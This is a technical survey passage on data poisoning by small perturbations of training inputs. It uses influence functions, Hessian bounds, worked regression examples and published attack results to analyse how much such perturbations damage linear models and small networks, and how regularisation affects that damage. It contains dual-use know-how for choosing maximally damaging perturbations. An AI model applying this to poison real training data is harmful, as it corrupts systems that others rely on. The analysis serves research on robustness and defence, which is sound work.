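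Koh and Liang used this kind of search. They moved every pixel a small step in the direction given by the sign of $g$, projected the result back onto the images that round to the same 8-bit values as the original, retrained the model, and repeated this 100 times. The repeated retraining was practical because they trained only the last layer of the network. Such a search finds only a local maximum, which can depend on the starting point.

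### Budgets over many samples

With $v=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}$ as before, the gradient for sample $i$ is $g_i=-\frac1nM_i^\top v$. If each sample has its own ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the attacker can solve for each one separately, and the dual norms add:

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n\|g_i\|_*=\varepsilon\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|M_i^\top v\|_*$$

An attacker might instead have a single budget for the whole dataset. If we stack all the perturbations into one vector with norm at most $\varepsilon$, the maximum is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the stacked gradient. For $\ell_2$ this is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i\|g_i\|_2^2}$, and each sample receives a perturbation proportional to its own gradient. For $\ell_1$ the entire budget goes to one coordinate of one sample. For $\ell_\infty$ the result is the same as with a separate budget of $\varepsilon$ for each sample, because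 both constraints limit every entry to $\varepsilon$ in absolute value.

Suppose $\|M_i^\top v\|_*$ is typically about $c$, regardless of the number of samples $n$. The predicted effect is then $\varepsilon c/n$ if one sample is perturbed and $\varepsilon c$ if all $n$ are, each within its own ball. If the samples share a fixed $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the predicted effect is $\varepsilon c/\sqrt n$. Koh and Liang likewise expected their attack on single images to become harder with more training data.

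A shared budget can also grow with the dataset. *Local Sensitivity Under Transport Restrictions* (Namkoong, 2026) studies quantities estimated from a probability distribution and limits the root-mean-square distance its points may move. The largest first-order change per unit of distance is then the root mean square of the influence function's slope. For the test loss of a trained model, this becomes $\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|M_i^\top v\|_2^2}$, which does not shrink with $n$ either. It is never smaller than the average for separate $\ell_2$ balls, because an attacker with a shared budget can move the samples that most affect the loss farther and the others less.

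Namkoong also allows the penalty for moving a point to depend on direction. If the penalty for moving a point by $\delta$ is $\delta^\top W\delta$, the best perturbation is proportional to $W^{-1}g$ instead of $g$. Someone altering photographs could choose $W$ to penalize changes more in smooth areas such as sky, where people notice them. If the permitted changes form a linear subspace, only the component of $g$ in that subspace matters. The theory requires data that can move continuously, so it covers purely discrete data only if they are first embedded in a continuous space.

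A better learning method can't always remove the effect of the perturbations. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) proves a lower bound for estimating the unknown centre of a distribution. If an attacker shifts a share $\eta$ of the samples by a distance $\delta$, any estimator that is accurate over a range of possible centres must move by at least about $\eta\delta$ on average. This is because the shifted data are hard to tell from unperturbed data whose centre is shifted by $\eta\delta$, and an accurate estimator must move when the centre does.

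This assumes that the test gradient keeps its size, which is reasonable for one chosen test point but often not for an average-loss attack. Training sets the gradient of the average training loss to zero. If the model generalises well, the gradient of the average test loss is therefore also small, and in standard cases shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. In the toy model that learns a mean, let $e$ be the distance between the learned mean and the true one. Moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction raises the average test loss by $\varepsilon e+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$. With 10,000 samples and a standard deviation of 1, $e$ is about 0.01, so even at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the quadratic term is about five times the linear one. The linear prediction can badly underestimate the effect of an average-loss attack, even in a model where the parameter shift is exactly linear.

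A related result comes from robust optimisation, where a decision-maker prepares for the worst distribution within a certain distance of the data. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) proves that, for small distances, re-optimising the decision brings no first-order gain over keeping the original optimum. The original decision already minimises the loss, so small adjustments to it barely change that loss. A poisoner can change the test loss to first order only to the extent that its minimum differs from that of the training loss.

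### What the mixed derivative consists of

To see which properties of a model make $g$ large, one can split $M$ into simpler parts. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the model's outputs, such as one score per class, and let the loss depend on the input and the parameters only through them: $L(x,y;\theta)=\ell(f(x;\theta),y)$. The input Jacobian $J_x$ has one row per output and one column per input number, and the parameter Jacobian $J_\theta$ has one column per parameter. By the chain rule, the parameter gradient is $J_\theta^\top\nabla_f\ell$. Differentiating this with respect to $x$ by the product rule gives

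$$M=\underbrace{J_\theta^\top(\nabla_f^2\ell)\,J_x}_{\text{output term}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial f_k}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta f_k}_{\text{residual term}}$$

Reading the output term from right to left shows how a perturbation $\delta$ affects the parameter gradient. The perturbation changes the outputs by $J_x\delta$, the curvature of the loss converts this into a change in the loss gradient with respect to the outputs, and $J_\theta^\top$ maps that to a change in the parameter gradient. The residual term arises because the input also affects how strongly each parameter acts on the outputs. If the loss is half the squared error, the weights $\partial\ell/\partial f_k$ in this term are the prediction errors, so the term vanishes for a sample that the model fits perfectly.

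In linear regression with outputs $\theta^\top x$ and this loss, the formula becomes $M=x\theta^\top+(\theta^\top x-y)I$. For the first point of the two-point regression, the output term is 1.2 and the residual term is −0.8, so $M=0.4$. Multiplying $M$ by $-\frac1n H^{-1}=-\frac12\cdot\frac1{2.5}$ gives the slope of −0.08 from the previous section.

### A bound from the Jacobian norms

The split leads to an upper bound on the predicted damage under an $\ell_2$ limit. Let $\|A\|$ denote the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The stretching factor of a product is at most the product of the factors, and the stretching factor of a sum is at most their sum. If the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of $H$ is positive, the inverse Hessian stretches a vector by at most $1/\lambda_{\min}$. Together these facts give

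$$\|g_i\|_2\le\frac{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\|_2}{n\,\lambda_{\min}}\Big(\|J_\theta\|\,\|\nabla_f^2\ell\|\,\|J_x\|+\|R_i\|\Big)$$

where $R_i$ is the residual term and the Jacobians are those of sample $i$. If the attacker perturbs every sample within its own ball, the total is at most $\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\|_2/\lambda_{\min}$ times the average of the bracket. The factor $\|\nabla_f^2\ell\|$ is 1 for half the squared error and at most $\tfrac12$ for the usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier, so it plays a minor role. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), a paper on backdoor attacks, similarly uses the smallest eigenvalue to bound how far $k$ poisoned samples move a linear classifier, and calls the convexity this requires a strong assumption.

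The bound can be far too high, mostly because of $\lambda_{\min}$. It assumes that the perturbation pushes the parameters along the flattest direction of the training loss and that the test loss is steepest in that same direction. If the curvatures are 100 and 0.001 and the test gradient lies along the direction with curvature 100, the inverse Hessian divides the gradient by 100 while the bound multiplies it by 1,000, which alone makes the bound too high by a factor of 100,000. Neural networks usually have many nearly flat directions, which make the bound enormous, and sometimes negative curvature, which makes it inapplicable. Adding a damping constant to the Hessian makes the bound apply again, but it is still too high to be useful. Rosser and colleagues used a constant of $10^{-8}$ in their image experiments, which limits the stretching factor of the inverse only to $10^8$.

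Other steps loosen the bound less. Adding the norms of the output term and the residual term ignores that the terms can cancel. In the two-point regression, the bracket is $1.2+0.8=2$, but the true value is 0.4. An $\ell_\infty$ limit adds a further factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the input, because the $\ell_\infty$ ball contains perturbations whose $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt d$ times its radius.

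The bound also doesn't guarantee a limit on the damage, because it limits only the slope of the test loss at $\delta=0$. The true increase can exceed what the slope predicts, as it does for the average-loss attack on a mean. An attacker or auditor who wants a number can compute $\|M_i^\top v\|_*$ directly with the inner-product shortcut, without the separate norms. The bound is more useful for showing which factors affect the damage. For instance, adding a penalty of $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by $\lambda$ at a given $\theta$, which shrinks the response most in the flattest directions.

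### Which samples matter most

Koh and Liang found that attacks on ambiguous and mislabelled training images were effective. They attribute this to the images' high loss, which produces a large parameter gradient and therefore a large influence on the model. One successful attack used a photograph of a dog and a fish, which the model classified with 77% confidence, the lowest in the training set. The next lowest was 90%.

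That explanation concerns how much a sample's presence matters, whereas the effect of a perturbation depends on how fast the sample's gradient changes with its input. In the toy model with inputs 1, 2 and 6, the input 6 has the highest loss, yet $M=-1$ for all three, so moving any of them by 0.1 shifts the mean by the same amount. High loss makes a sample sensitive to perturbation mainly through the residual term, which the toy model lacks. Most classifiers have one, so poorly fitted samples are a reasonable place to start looking, but the right measure of sensitivity is $\|g_i\|_*$.

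*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on the same shortcut. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from recorded experience, and the error on a sample is the gap between two estimates of how good an action was. The paper derives that a sample's influence is proportional to this error and concludes that favouring samples with large errors is mathematically optimal. But the derivation uses the influence of reweighting a sample, omits the inverse Hessian because computing it takes too long, and assumes that the size of the parameter gradient varies little. It therefore supports using the error as an easily computed guide, but doesn't establish that the method is optimal.

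The direction in which a sample pushes the parameters also matters. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the resistance of the other training points. If few samples vary in some direction, the parameters can move that way without raising the loss on the rest. Koh and Liang found that their attack perturbed images in directions of low variance. A moderately sensitive sample that acts along such a direction can therefore do more harm than a very sensitive one whose effect the other samples counteract.

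For a support vector machine, Demontis and colleagues derive a gradient proportional to the weight the training algorithm gives to the sample. Samples outside the margin have zero weight, so the linear theory predicts that perturbing them has no effect. A large enough perturbation can still push such a sample into the margin, where it begins to affect the trained model.

### Confident fits

One might expect a model that fits its training data confidently to be safe, since the errors are tiny. For logistic regression the matter is more complicated. With labels $y=\pm1$, let $s$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label of a training sample, and let $z=s(1-s)$. In the notation used here, the formulas of Demontis and colleagues read

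$$M=z\,x\theta^\top-y\,s\,I,\qquad H=\frac1n\sum_i z_i\,x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I$$

with $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty on large parameters. As a fit becomes confident, $s$ and $z$ both approach zero, and $M$ shrinks. If only one sample is confidently fitted, the others keep $H$ large, and perturbing that sample does little. If all samples are confidently fitted, $H$ shrinks too, and its inverse grows.

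Take a model with a single parameter in which every training sample has $x=1$ and $y=1$. At the optimum, the pull of the data balances the penalty, so $s=\lambda\theta$. When $s$ is small, $z\approx s$, which gives $M\approx\lambda\theta(\theta-1)$ and $H\approx\lambda(\theta+1)$. The penalty strength cancels from the ratio:

$$H^{-1}M\approx\frac{\theta(\theta-1)}{\theta+1}$$

A weaker penalty lets $\theta$ grow, so the parameters shift more per unit of perturbation as the model becomes more confident, even though $M$ tends to zero. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the confidence from 84% to 99.5%. When all inputs move together, it also raises the shift per unit of perturbation from 0.25 to 3.6.

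The effect on the test loss depends on the test point. For a test point that resembles the training data, the test gradient is also $s$, and it shrinks enough that the loss amplification falls from 0.041 to 0.019. For a test point with the opposite label, which the model misclassifies, the gradient stays close to 1 and the amplification rises from 0.21 to 3.5. Neither the small mixed derivative nor the small Hessian alone determines the outcome. Rosser and colleagues report difficulty changing the answers of highly confident models with their perturbations, which fits the result for a well-classified test point.

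### Sensitivity to test inputs and to training inputs

The input Jacobian is better known from research on changes to test inputs. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured the Jacobian of the class probabilities in thousands of trained networks. They took the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which describes the average response to random noise rather than the worst case. Networks with a smaller value tended to do better on new data. The parameters stay fixed during these measurements, so the result concerns changes to the inputs of a trained model.

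The derivative of the learned parameters with respect to the data, $-\frac1nH^{-1}M$, determines how a small change to a training input affects them. The input Jacobian appears in this derivative only as one factor of the output term, so a model can have an input Jacobian of zero and still be open to poisoning. For example, fitting $\theta x$ to the points $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ gives $\hat\theta=0$ because the labels cancel. The model then returns zero for every test input, so perturbing a test input does not change the output. However, moving the first training input from 1 to 1.1 raises $\hat\theta$ to 0.045, entirely because of the residual term.

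The terminology makes the two easy to confuse. Demontis and colleagues argue that models with small "input gradients" are more robust to both test-time attacks and poisoning. For test-time attacks, they mean the gradient of the loss with respect to the test input. For poisoning, they mean the gradient of the loss on clean data with respect to the poisoning sample, which corresponds to $g$ and includes the inverse Hessian. Strong regularisation tends to reduce both gradients, but measuring one does not give the other.

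### Local-shift sensitivity

Statisticians had studied the response of an estimate to slightly shifted data long before anyone used it for attacks. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, a survey of methods that tolerate imperfect data, describes the influence function as the central tool and proposes two limits on it. A limit on its size, the gross-error sensitivity, restricts the harm from a wildly wrong observation. A limit on its slope, the local-shift sensitivity, restricts the effect of "wiggling" the observations, for example by rounding. Yatracos (2016), in *The Derivative of Influence Function, Location Breakdown Point*, gives Hampel's formula for the second limit. With $\psi(x)$ for the influence function, it is

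$$\Lambda=\sup_{x\ne x'}\frac{\|\psi(x)-\psi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

For a trained model, $\psi(x)=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(x,y;\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss at $\hat\theta$. The derivative of $\psi$ with respect to the input is $-H^{-1}M$, where $M=\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(x,y;\hat\theta)$. If this derivative exists everywhere, $\Lambda$ is its largest spectral norm. To first order, moving one of the $n$ training samples by $\varepsilon$ shifts the parameters by at most $\Lambda\varepsilon/n$, and moving every sample by $\varepsilon$ shifts them by at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$. Koh and Liang's formula for the parameter shift also uses the difference $\psi(x)-\psi(x')$.

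An estimator that resists gross errors can still be sensitive to small shifts. The influence function of the mean, $x$ minus the mean, has a slope of only 1, but it is unbounded, so one absurd value can move the estimate arbitrarily far. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) describes this risk for any unbounded influence function. The median's influence function is bounded but jumps at the median itself, which makes $\Lambda$ infinite. Namkoong similarly warns that statistical precision does not guarantee stability under small shifts, citing two regression functions that had the same variance, and hence the same contribution to sampling error, but mean squared slopes of 12 and 808.

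An infinite $\Lambda$ does not mean unlimited damage. If every observation moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the median also moves by at most $\varepsilon$, exactly like the mean. The jump affects only the few observations near the median, and $\Lambda$ treats all of them as if they were there. Yatracos criticises the measure for this reason, because a supremum over all possible points is not a local quantity, and works with the derivative of the influence function at a given point instead. In least-squares regression, the derivative for the slope coefficient is

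$$\frac{r-\beta(x-\bar x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

where $r$ is the residual, $\beta$ the slope and $\bar x$ the mean input. It grows without limit for remote points, so $\Lambda$ is infinite here too, although the derivative is finite at every sample the attacker could actually perturb. The numerator contains both parts of $M$, with $r$ from the residual term and $\beta(x-\bar x)$ from the output term.

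Even at the right point, the derivative does not show how soon the response begins to curve away from a straight line. Genton and Ruiz-Gazen show this with a "hair-plot", which has one curve for each observation and plots the estimate against the amount added to that observation. All the curves meet at the original estimate, where the amount added is zero. The linear theory uses their slopes at that point, and its prediction for each observation can be trusted as long as the curve stays close to its tangent.

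## Exact calculations in linear models

In a least-squares regression, one can compute both the curve and its tangent exactly, because refitting takes only a division. Fit $y=\theta x$, with no intercept, to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2). The slope is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}=\frac{11}{14}\approx0.786$$

At the test point (4, 4) the model predicts 3.143, so half the squared error is 0.367. The gradient of this test loss with respect to $\theta$ is −3.43, so the attacker wants a flatter line.

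The Hessian of the average training loss is $H=14/3$. The mixed derivative of each sample's loss with respect to $\theta$ and $x_i$ is $M_i=2\hat\theta x_i-y_i$, or 0.571, 1.143 and 2.714 for the three points. Multiplying each $M_i$ by $-\frac1nH^{-1}=-\frac1{14}$ and then by −3.43, the derivative of the test loss with respect to $\theta$, gives the derivatives of the test loss with respect to the three inputs, about 0.140, 0.280 and 0.665.

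The third input matters most for two reasons. Its mixed derivative of 2.714 is the sum of an output term (the product of the Jacobians), 2.357, and a residual term, 0.357. The output term, $\hat\theta x_i$, is largest for the third point because that point is farthest from the origin. The residual term is positive because the line passes above the third point. The line passes below the other two points, so their residual terms are negative and cancel part of their output terms.

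| Change to the training inputs | Linear prediction | Exact increase in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Third input +0.1 | 0.0665 | 0.0685 |
| Third input +1 | 0.665 | 0.794 |
| All three inputs +0.1 | 0.1085 | 0.1125 |
| Shared $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 | 0.0735 | 0.0751 |

In the last row, the attacker moves the third input by 0.090 and the first by 0.019. The linear prediction is 2 to 4% too low for the small changes and 16% too low for the large one.

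### Two errors, and their direction

Moving the third input from 3 to 4 lowers the slope by exactly 1/6, or about 0.167, while the linear theory predicts 0.194. The actual shift is smaller because the larger input raises the sum of squares from 14 to 21, which makes the slope harder to move. The linear theory still underestimates the damage because the test loss curves upwards. The fall of 1/6 adds 0.571 to the loss through the gradient and another 0.222 through the curvature.

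For least squares, a single Newton step from the old slope removes the first error, because the new training loss is a parabola and the step reaches its minimum. At the old slope, the third sample's gradient changes by 3.5. Dividing this by the new sum of squares, 21, gives a step of exactly 1/6. The influence-function estimate for large changes keeps the old curvature, as in the two-point regression, and gives 0.25.

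When a change lowers the curvature, the same estimate is too small. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point this out for deleted samples in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, contrary to the common belief that influence functions are accurate in linear models. The true change is $1/(1-h)$ times the estimated change, where $h$ is the sample's leverage, here its share of the sum of squared inputs. Deleting the third point, which has a leverage of 9/14, raises the slope from 0.786 to 1, but the estimate gives only 0.862.

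The test point also affects the direction of the error:

| Test point | Third input | Linear prediction | Exact increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | from 3 to 4 | 0.665 | 0.794 |
| (4, 2) | from 3 to 2 | 0.886 | 1.347 |
| (4, 8) | from 3 to 4 | 3.77 | 3.46 |

For the test point (4, 2), the attacker wants a steeper line and lowers the input. The sum of squares falls to 9, so the slope moves farther than predicted, and the curvature of the test loss adds to the error. The test point (4, 8) is so far from the line that its loss is nearly linear over the relevant range, so the error comes mainly from overestimating the shift in slope. Even for (4, 4), the predicted loss is too high once the third input moves by more than about 5.8. Raising that input cannot push the slope below zero, so the actual test loss stays below 8.

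The combined effect of several changes can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Moving each of the three inputs by 0.1 separately raises the loss by a total of 0.1140, slightly more than moving them together. In the earlier model that learns a mean, moving them together raised the loss more. Hu and colleagues prove that both can happen when samples are deleted from a regression. If two identical samples each have a leverage of 0.4, deleting both shifts a prediction six times as far as deleting one. In other pairs, the samples' effects partly cancel, so deleting both shifts the prediction less than deleting only the more influential one.

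### Flat directions and the price of a ridge penalty

If two directions have curvatures of 0.01 and 1, changing the gradient by 1 unit in each direction shifts the parameters by 100 units in the first and 1 in the second. A ridge penalty of $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ with $\lambda=0.09$ raises the curvatures to 0.10 and 1.09. This reduces the shift in the first direction from 100 to 10, and in the second from 1 to about 0.92.

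In flat directions, the linear prediction also becomes inaccurate at smaller perturbations. Suppose every sample has a coordinate of +0.1 or −0.1 in some direction, which gives a curvature of 0.01, and the labels fit a coefficient $\beta$ exactly. If an attacker shrinks all these coordinates by a fraction $t$, the coefficient becomes $\beta/(1-t)$, while the linear prediction is $\beta(1+t)$. Moving each coordinate 0.05 toward zero doubles the coefficient, while the linear prediction is a 50% increase. Moving each one by 0.09 multiplies the coefficient by 10, while the linear prediction is a factor of 1.9. At 0.1, the feature is zero in every sample and the data no longer determine the coefficient.

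The penalty prevents this, but it makes the fit worse. In a direction with curvature $h$, it multiplies the fitted coefficient by $h/(h+\lambda)$ (Hastie, 2020, *Ridge Regularization*). Here, this shrinks the coefficient to 92% of its unpenalized value in the steep direction and 10% in the flat one. If both coefficients were 1, the penalty would raise half the squared training error by only about 0.004 in the flat direction and 0.003 in the steep one. But for a test point one unit out along the flat direction, the model would predict 0.1 instead of 1, an error of 0.405 on the same scale. The penalty therefore increases error mainly on the test points that were most exposed to the attack.

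A penalty can increase loss amplification. In the worked example, a penalty that raises the curvature from 14/3 to 5 reduces the parameter shift per unit change in the third input from 0.194 to 0.160. It also flattens the line, which raises the clean loss at (4, 4) from 0.367 to 0.569 and makes the test gradient steeper. As a result, the derivative of the test loss with respect to the third input rises slightly, from 0.665 to 0.683. At (4, 2), where a flatter line fits better, the same penalty reduces both the clean loss and the size of the derivative.

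The best penalty therefore depends on the data and the attack. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, found that too strong a penalty made classifiers underfit clean data, while too weak a penalty left them vulnerable to attack. When they used a small trusted dataset to choose the penalty, the chosen value grew with the number of poisoned samples. Their attacker could place poisoned samples anywhere in the valid range, so the changes to the data were often large.

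One could instead penalise the gradient of the output with respect to the input. In a linear model this gradient is $\theta$, so the penalty is equivalent to increasing the ridge penalty. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) notes this equivalence and proves that, in a nonlinear kernel regression, strengthening an input-gradient penalty always increases the training error.

Hastie shows that adding many randomly perturbed copies of each sample, with the labels unchanged, approximates a ridge penalty. In the worked example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the sum of squares from 14 to 14.03 and lowers the slope by 0.0017. An attacker who raises all three inputs by 0.1 lowers the slope by 0.0306, about 18 times as much.

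### The best point to add, and the best change to the features

In some regressions, one can also solve for the attack itself. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, consider an attacker who adds one sample $(x_0,y_0)$ to change a chosen coefficient. The attacker has an energy budget $\eta$, which limits the $\ell_2$ length of the vector containing both the input and the label. With $X$ as the matrix of training inputs, $\beta_0$ as the original coefficients and $A=(X^\top X)^{-1}$, the new coefficients are

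$$\hat\beta=\beta_0+\frac{A x_0\,(y_0-x_0^\top\beta_0)}{1+x_0^\top A x_0}$$

The numerator grows with the new sample's error under the old model, and the denominator accounts for the curvature the sample adds. Both are quadratic in the attacker's choice. Li and colleagues rescale the variables to turn the ratio into a quadratic form over an ellipsoid. The matrix of this form has exactly one negative eigenvalue. Its eigenvector gives the best point for lowering the coefficient, and the lowest value the attacker can reach is

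$$\beta_{0,i}-\eta^2\Big(c^\top h+\|c\|\sqrt{\tfrac12+\|h\|^2}\Big)$$

where $c=Ga$, $h=G\beta_0$, $a$ is column $i$ of $A$, and $G=\big(2(I+\eta^2A)\big)^{-1/2}$.

In the worked example with a budget of 1, the best point to add is about (0.89, −0.46), which lowers the slope by 0.070. With a budget of 0.1, adding a point lowers the slope by only 0.0007, while perturbing the existing inputs with the same $\ell_2$ budget lowers it by 0.021, about 28 times as much. A new sample at the origin has no effect on a regression without an intercept, so the damage from a small added sample grows with the square of its size, whereas the effect of moving an existing sample is proportional to the distance moved.

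Li and colleagues tested their solution on 536 days of returns from the Istanbul Stock Exchange, which they predicted from seven international indexes. Adding one day changed the chosen coefficient greatly, and far more than the best of 10,000 random points with the same budget, but it also changed other coefficients. A second method, which penalised changes to the other coefficients, could reduce one coefficient to zero while leaving the rest almost unchanged. However, the budgets ranged from 0.1 to 1, and a stock index usually moves by only 0.01 or 0.02 (one or two per cent) in a day, so the added days would look nothing like real ones.

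Their other attack perturbs the existing inputs but not the labels. The attacker adds a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ to $X$, which moves every sample along the same direction $v$ by an amount that can differ between samples. A single $\ell_2$ budget limits the whole perturbation. Changes to one entry, one sample or one feature are special cases. Once the budget reaches the smallest singular value of $X$, the attacker can make $X$ nearly singular, and the damage is unbounded. This happens when the root-mean-square movement per sample reaches $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature. For a curvature of 0.01, that is 0.1, the same distance at which the feature vanished in the flat-direction example. The linear prediction is still finite at that distance.

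For smaller budgets, Li and colleagues optimise $u$ and $v$ in turn. They prove that this leads to a critical point, which need not be the worst perturbation. Finding the true worst case is difficult even in simple models:

- Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, study regressions that predict a key's position in a sorted list. They prove that the most harmful single key to insert lies next to an existing one. Choosing several keys one at a time is not always optimal, but in 3,000 small cases it reached at least 93% of the maximum loss.
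- *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) presents attacks stronger than earlier ones, with no known distance from the optimum.
- Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, rewrite the two-level problem exactly as a single one. Their reformulation gave much tighter upper bounds on the damage, but proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult.

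### Which data make linear classifiers hard to poison

For classifiers, the damage from poisoning can depend more on the dataset than on the choice of attack. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading average-loss attacks on linear support vector machines. The attacker could add 3% extra samples, with any labels and any inputs in a permitted set, such as all images with valid pixel values. On most datasets the four attacks did similar damage, but the amount of damage varied greatly between datasets.

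Suya and colleagues relate this to three quantities measured along the clean classifier's weight vector: the distance between the class means (separation), the spread within the classes, and the width of the permitted set. The table gives the highest damage any of the four attacks achieved.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase (percentage points) | Separation / spread | Separation / width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
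| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census data) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dog and fish photographs | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, ambiguous messages removed | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A low clean error is weak evidence that a dataset resists poisoning, since the filtered Enron data had the lowest clean error and the largest increase. Neither ratio perfectly ranks the datasets by how easy they are to poison. The dog and fish photographs have a better separation-to-spread ratio than the digits 4 and 9 but a worse separation-to-width ratio, and they were slightly easier to poison. For Adult, the ratios track the increase in error only if one leaves out the test points that the clean model already misclassifies.

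Suya and colleagues also solve a one-dimensional case exactly. The two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means $\gamma_1<\gamma_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker may place samples between $-u$ and $u$. The classifier has a free threshold, but its weight can only be 1 or −1. An optimal attacker needs only the two extreme points, each with the wrong label. If the attack doesn't flip the weight, it moves the threshold by some distance $s$, and the error becomes

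$$\tfrac12\Phi\Big(\frac{\gamma_1-\gamma_2+2s}{2\sigma}\Big)+\tfrac12\Phi\Big(\frac{\gamma_1-\gamma_2-2s}{2\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, 3% poison moves the threshold by about 0.12 and raises the error from 2.28% to just 2.36%. The first-order effect is zero because the clean threshold already minimises the test error.

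If the attack flips the sign of the weight, the error rises to 97.7%. With 3% poison, that requires a $u$ of about 96, far outside the data. The training loss on a misclassified sample keeps growing with its distance from the threshold, so a few remote samples can outweigh all the clean ones. An attacker limited to small perturbations of real samples cannot place samples that far away.

For general data, Suya and colleagues prove that the poisoned error is at most the clean training loss (averaged over the distribution) plus the poison fraction times the loss at a distance equal to the permitted width. In the one-dimensional example with $u=5$, this bound is 41%, while the exact error is 2.36%. They acknowledge that their quantities don't predict the size of the increase and that the results on real datasets show correlation, not causation.

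The flip occurs because the restricted classifier has one minimum for each sign of the weight, and enough poison changes which is lower. The derivative at the original minimum doesn't reveal this change, but with only two minima, one can compute and compare both. Least squares has just one minimum, so every error in the linear prediction comes from curvature, and one can work out the error's direction. A neural network can have a vast number of minima, and one can't predict from the linear cases whether a small perturbation will move it to a different one, or how much damage that would do.

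## Tests of the linear prediction against retraining

For a neural network, no formula gives the true effect of a change to the training data, so the only way to check the linear prediction is to train again. One computes the predicted change in test loss, alters the data, retrains, and compares. Almost all published checks of this kind delete samples or change their weights, and very few alter the inputs. Deleting a sample $(x,y)$ takes away its weight of $1/n$, so the prediction becomes

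$$\Delta L_{\text{test}}\approx\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(x,y;\hat\theta)$$

Researchers usually summarise the comparison as a correlation. A Pearson correlation of 1 means the predicted and actual changes lie on a rising straight line. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses the linear datamodelling score (LDS). This is the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses across many retraining runs, each with a different random set of samples deleted. An LDS of 1 means the prediction puts the sets in the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Neither correlation measures whether the predicted changes are the right size, so the gradient that lacked its factor of $1/n$, and was therefore 1,800 times too large, would score as well as the corrected one.

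### What a deletion test says about a perturbation

In the formula for a perturbed input, $-M\delta$ replaces $\nabla_\theta L$, while the inverse Hessian and the test gradient stay the same. So if an estimate fails a deletion test because its inverse Hessian is poor, it will probably fail for perturbations too.

Success in predicting the effects of deletions carries over less well to perturbations. An approximate inverse can be accurate along the gradients of ordinary samples and poor along $M\delta$, especially since an attacker gains most from flat directions, where the inverse is hardest to estimate. Using the estimate to choose the perturbation adds another error. Suppose raising either of two pixels has an estimated effect of 1 per unit, but the true effects are 1 and 0. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker raises both by $\varepsilon$, expects an increase of $2\varepsilon$ and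 gets $\varepsilon$. Because the perturbation follows the signs of the estimate, it also follows the estimate's errors, which add up over thousands of pixels instead of cancelling. Randomly chosen deletions avoid this second error because the choice doesn't depend on the estimate.

Deleting a sample is in one respect a harder test of the linear approximation than perturbing it slightly. Deletion removes the sample's whole gradient, while a small perturbation changes only part of it, so the perturbation usually moves the parameters less and the approximation error is smaller. This advantage shrinks when the attacker perturbs every sample.

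### Early checks, and doubts about deep networks

Koh and Liang first tested the linear prediction on a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They took a misclassified test image, picked the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on its loss, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. This case favours the linear prediction because the training loss has a single minimum and each deletion removes only 1/55,000 of the data.

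They then trained a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 steps it had still not converged, and its Hessian had negative curvature in some directions, so they added 0.01 to every curvature. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. After deleting each image, however, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch. The test therefore shows how well the estimate predicts the result of continued training, which may not reach the same parameters as a new run.

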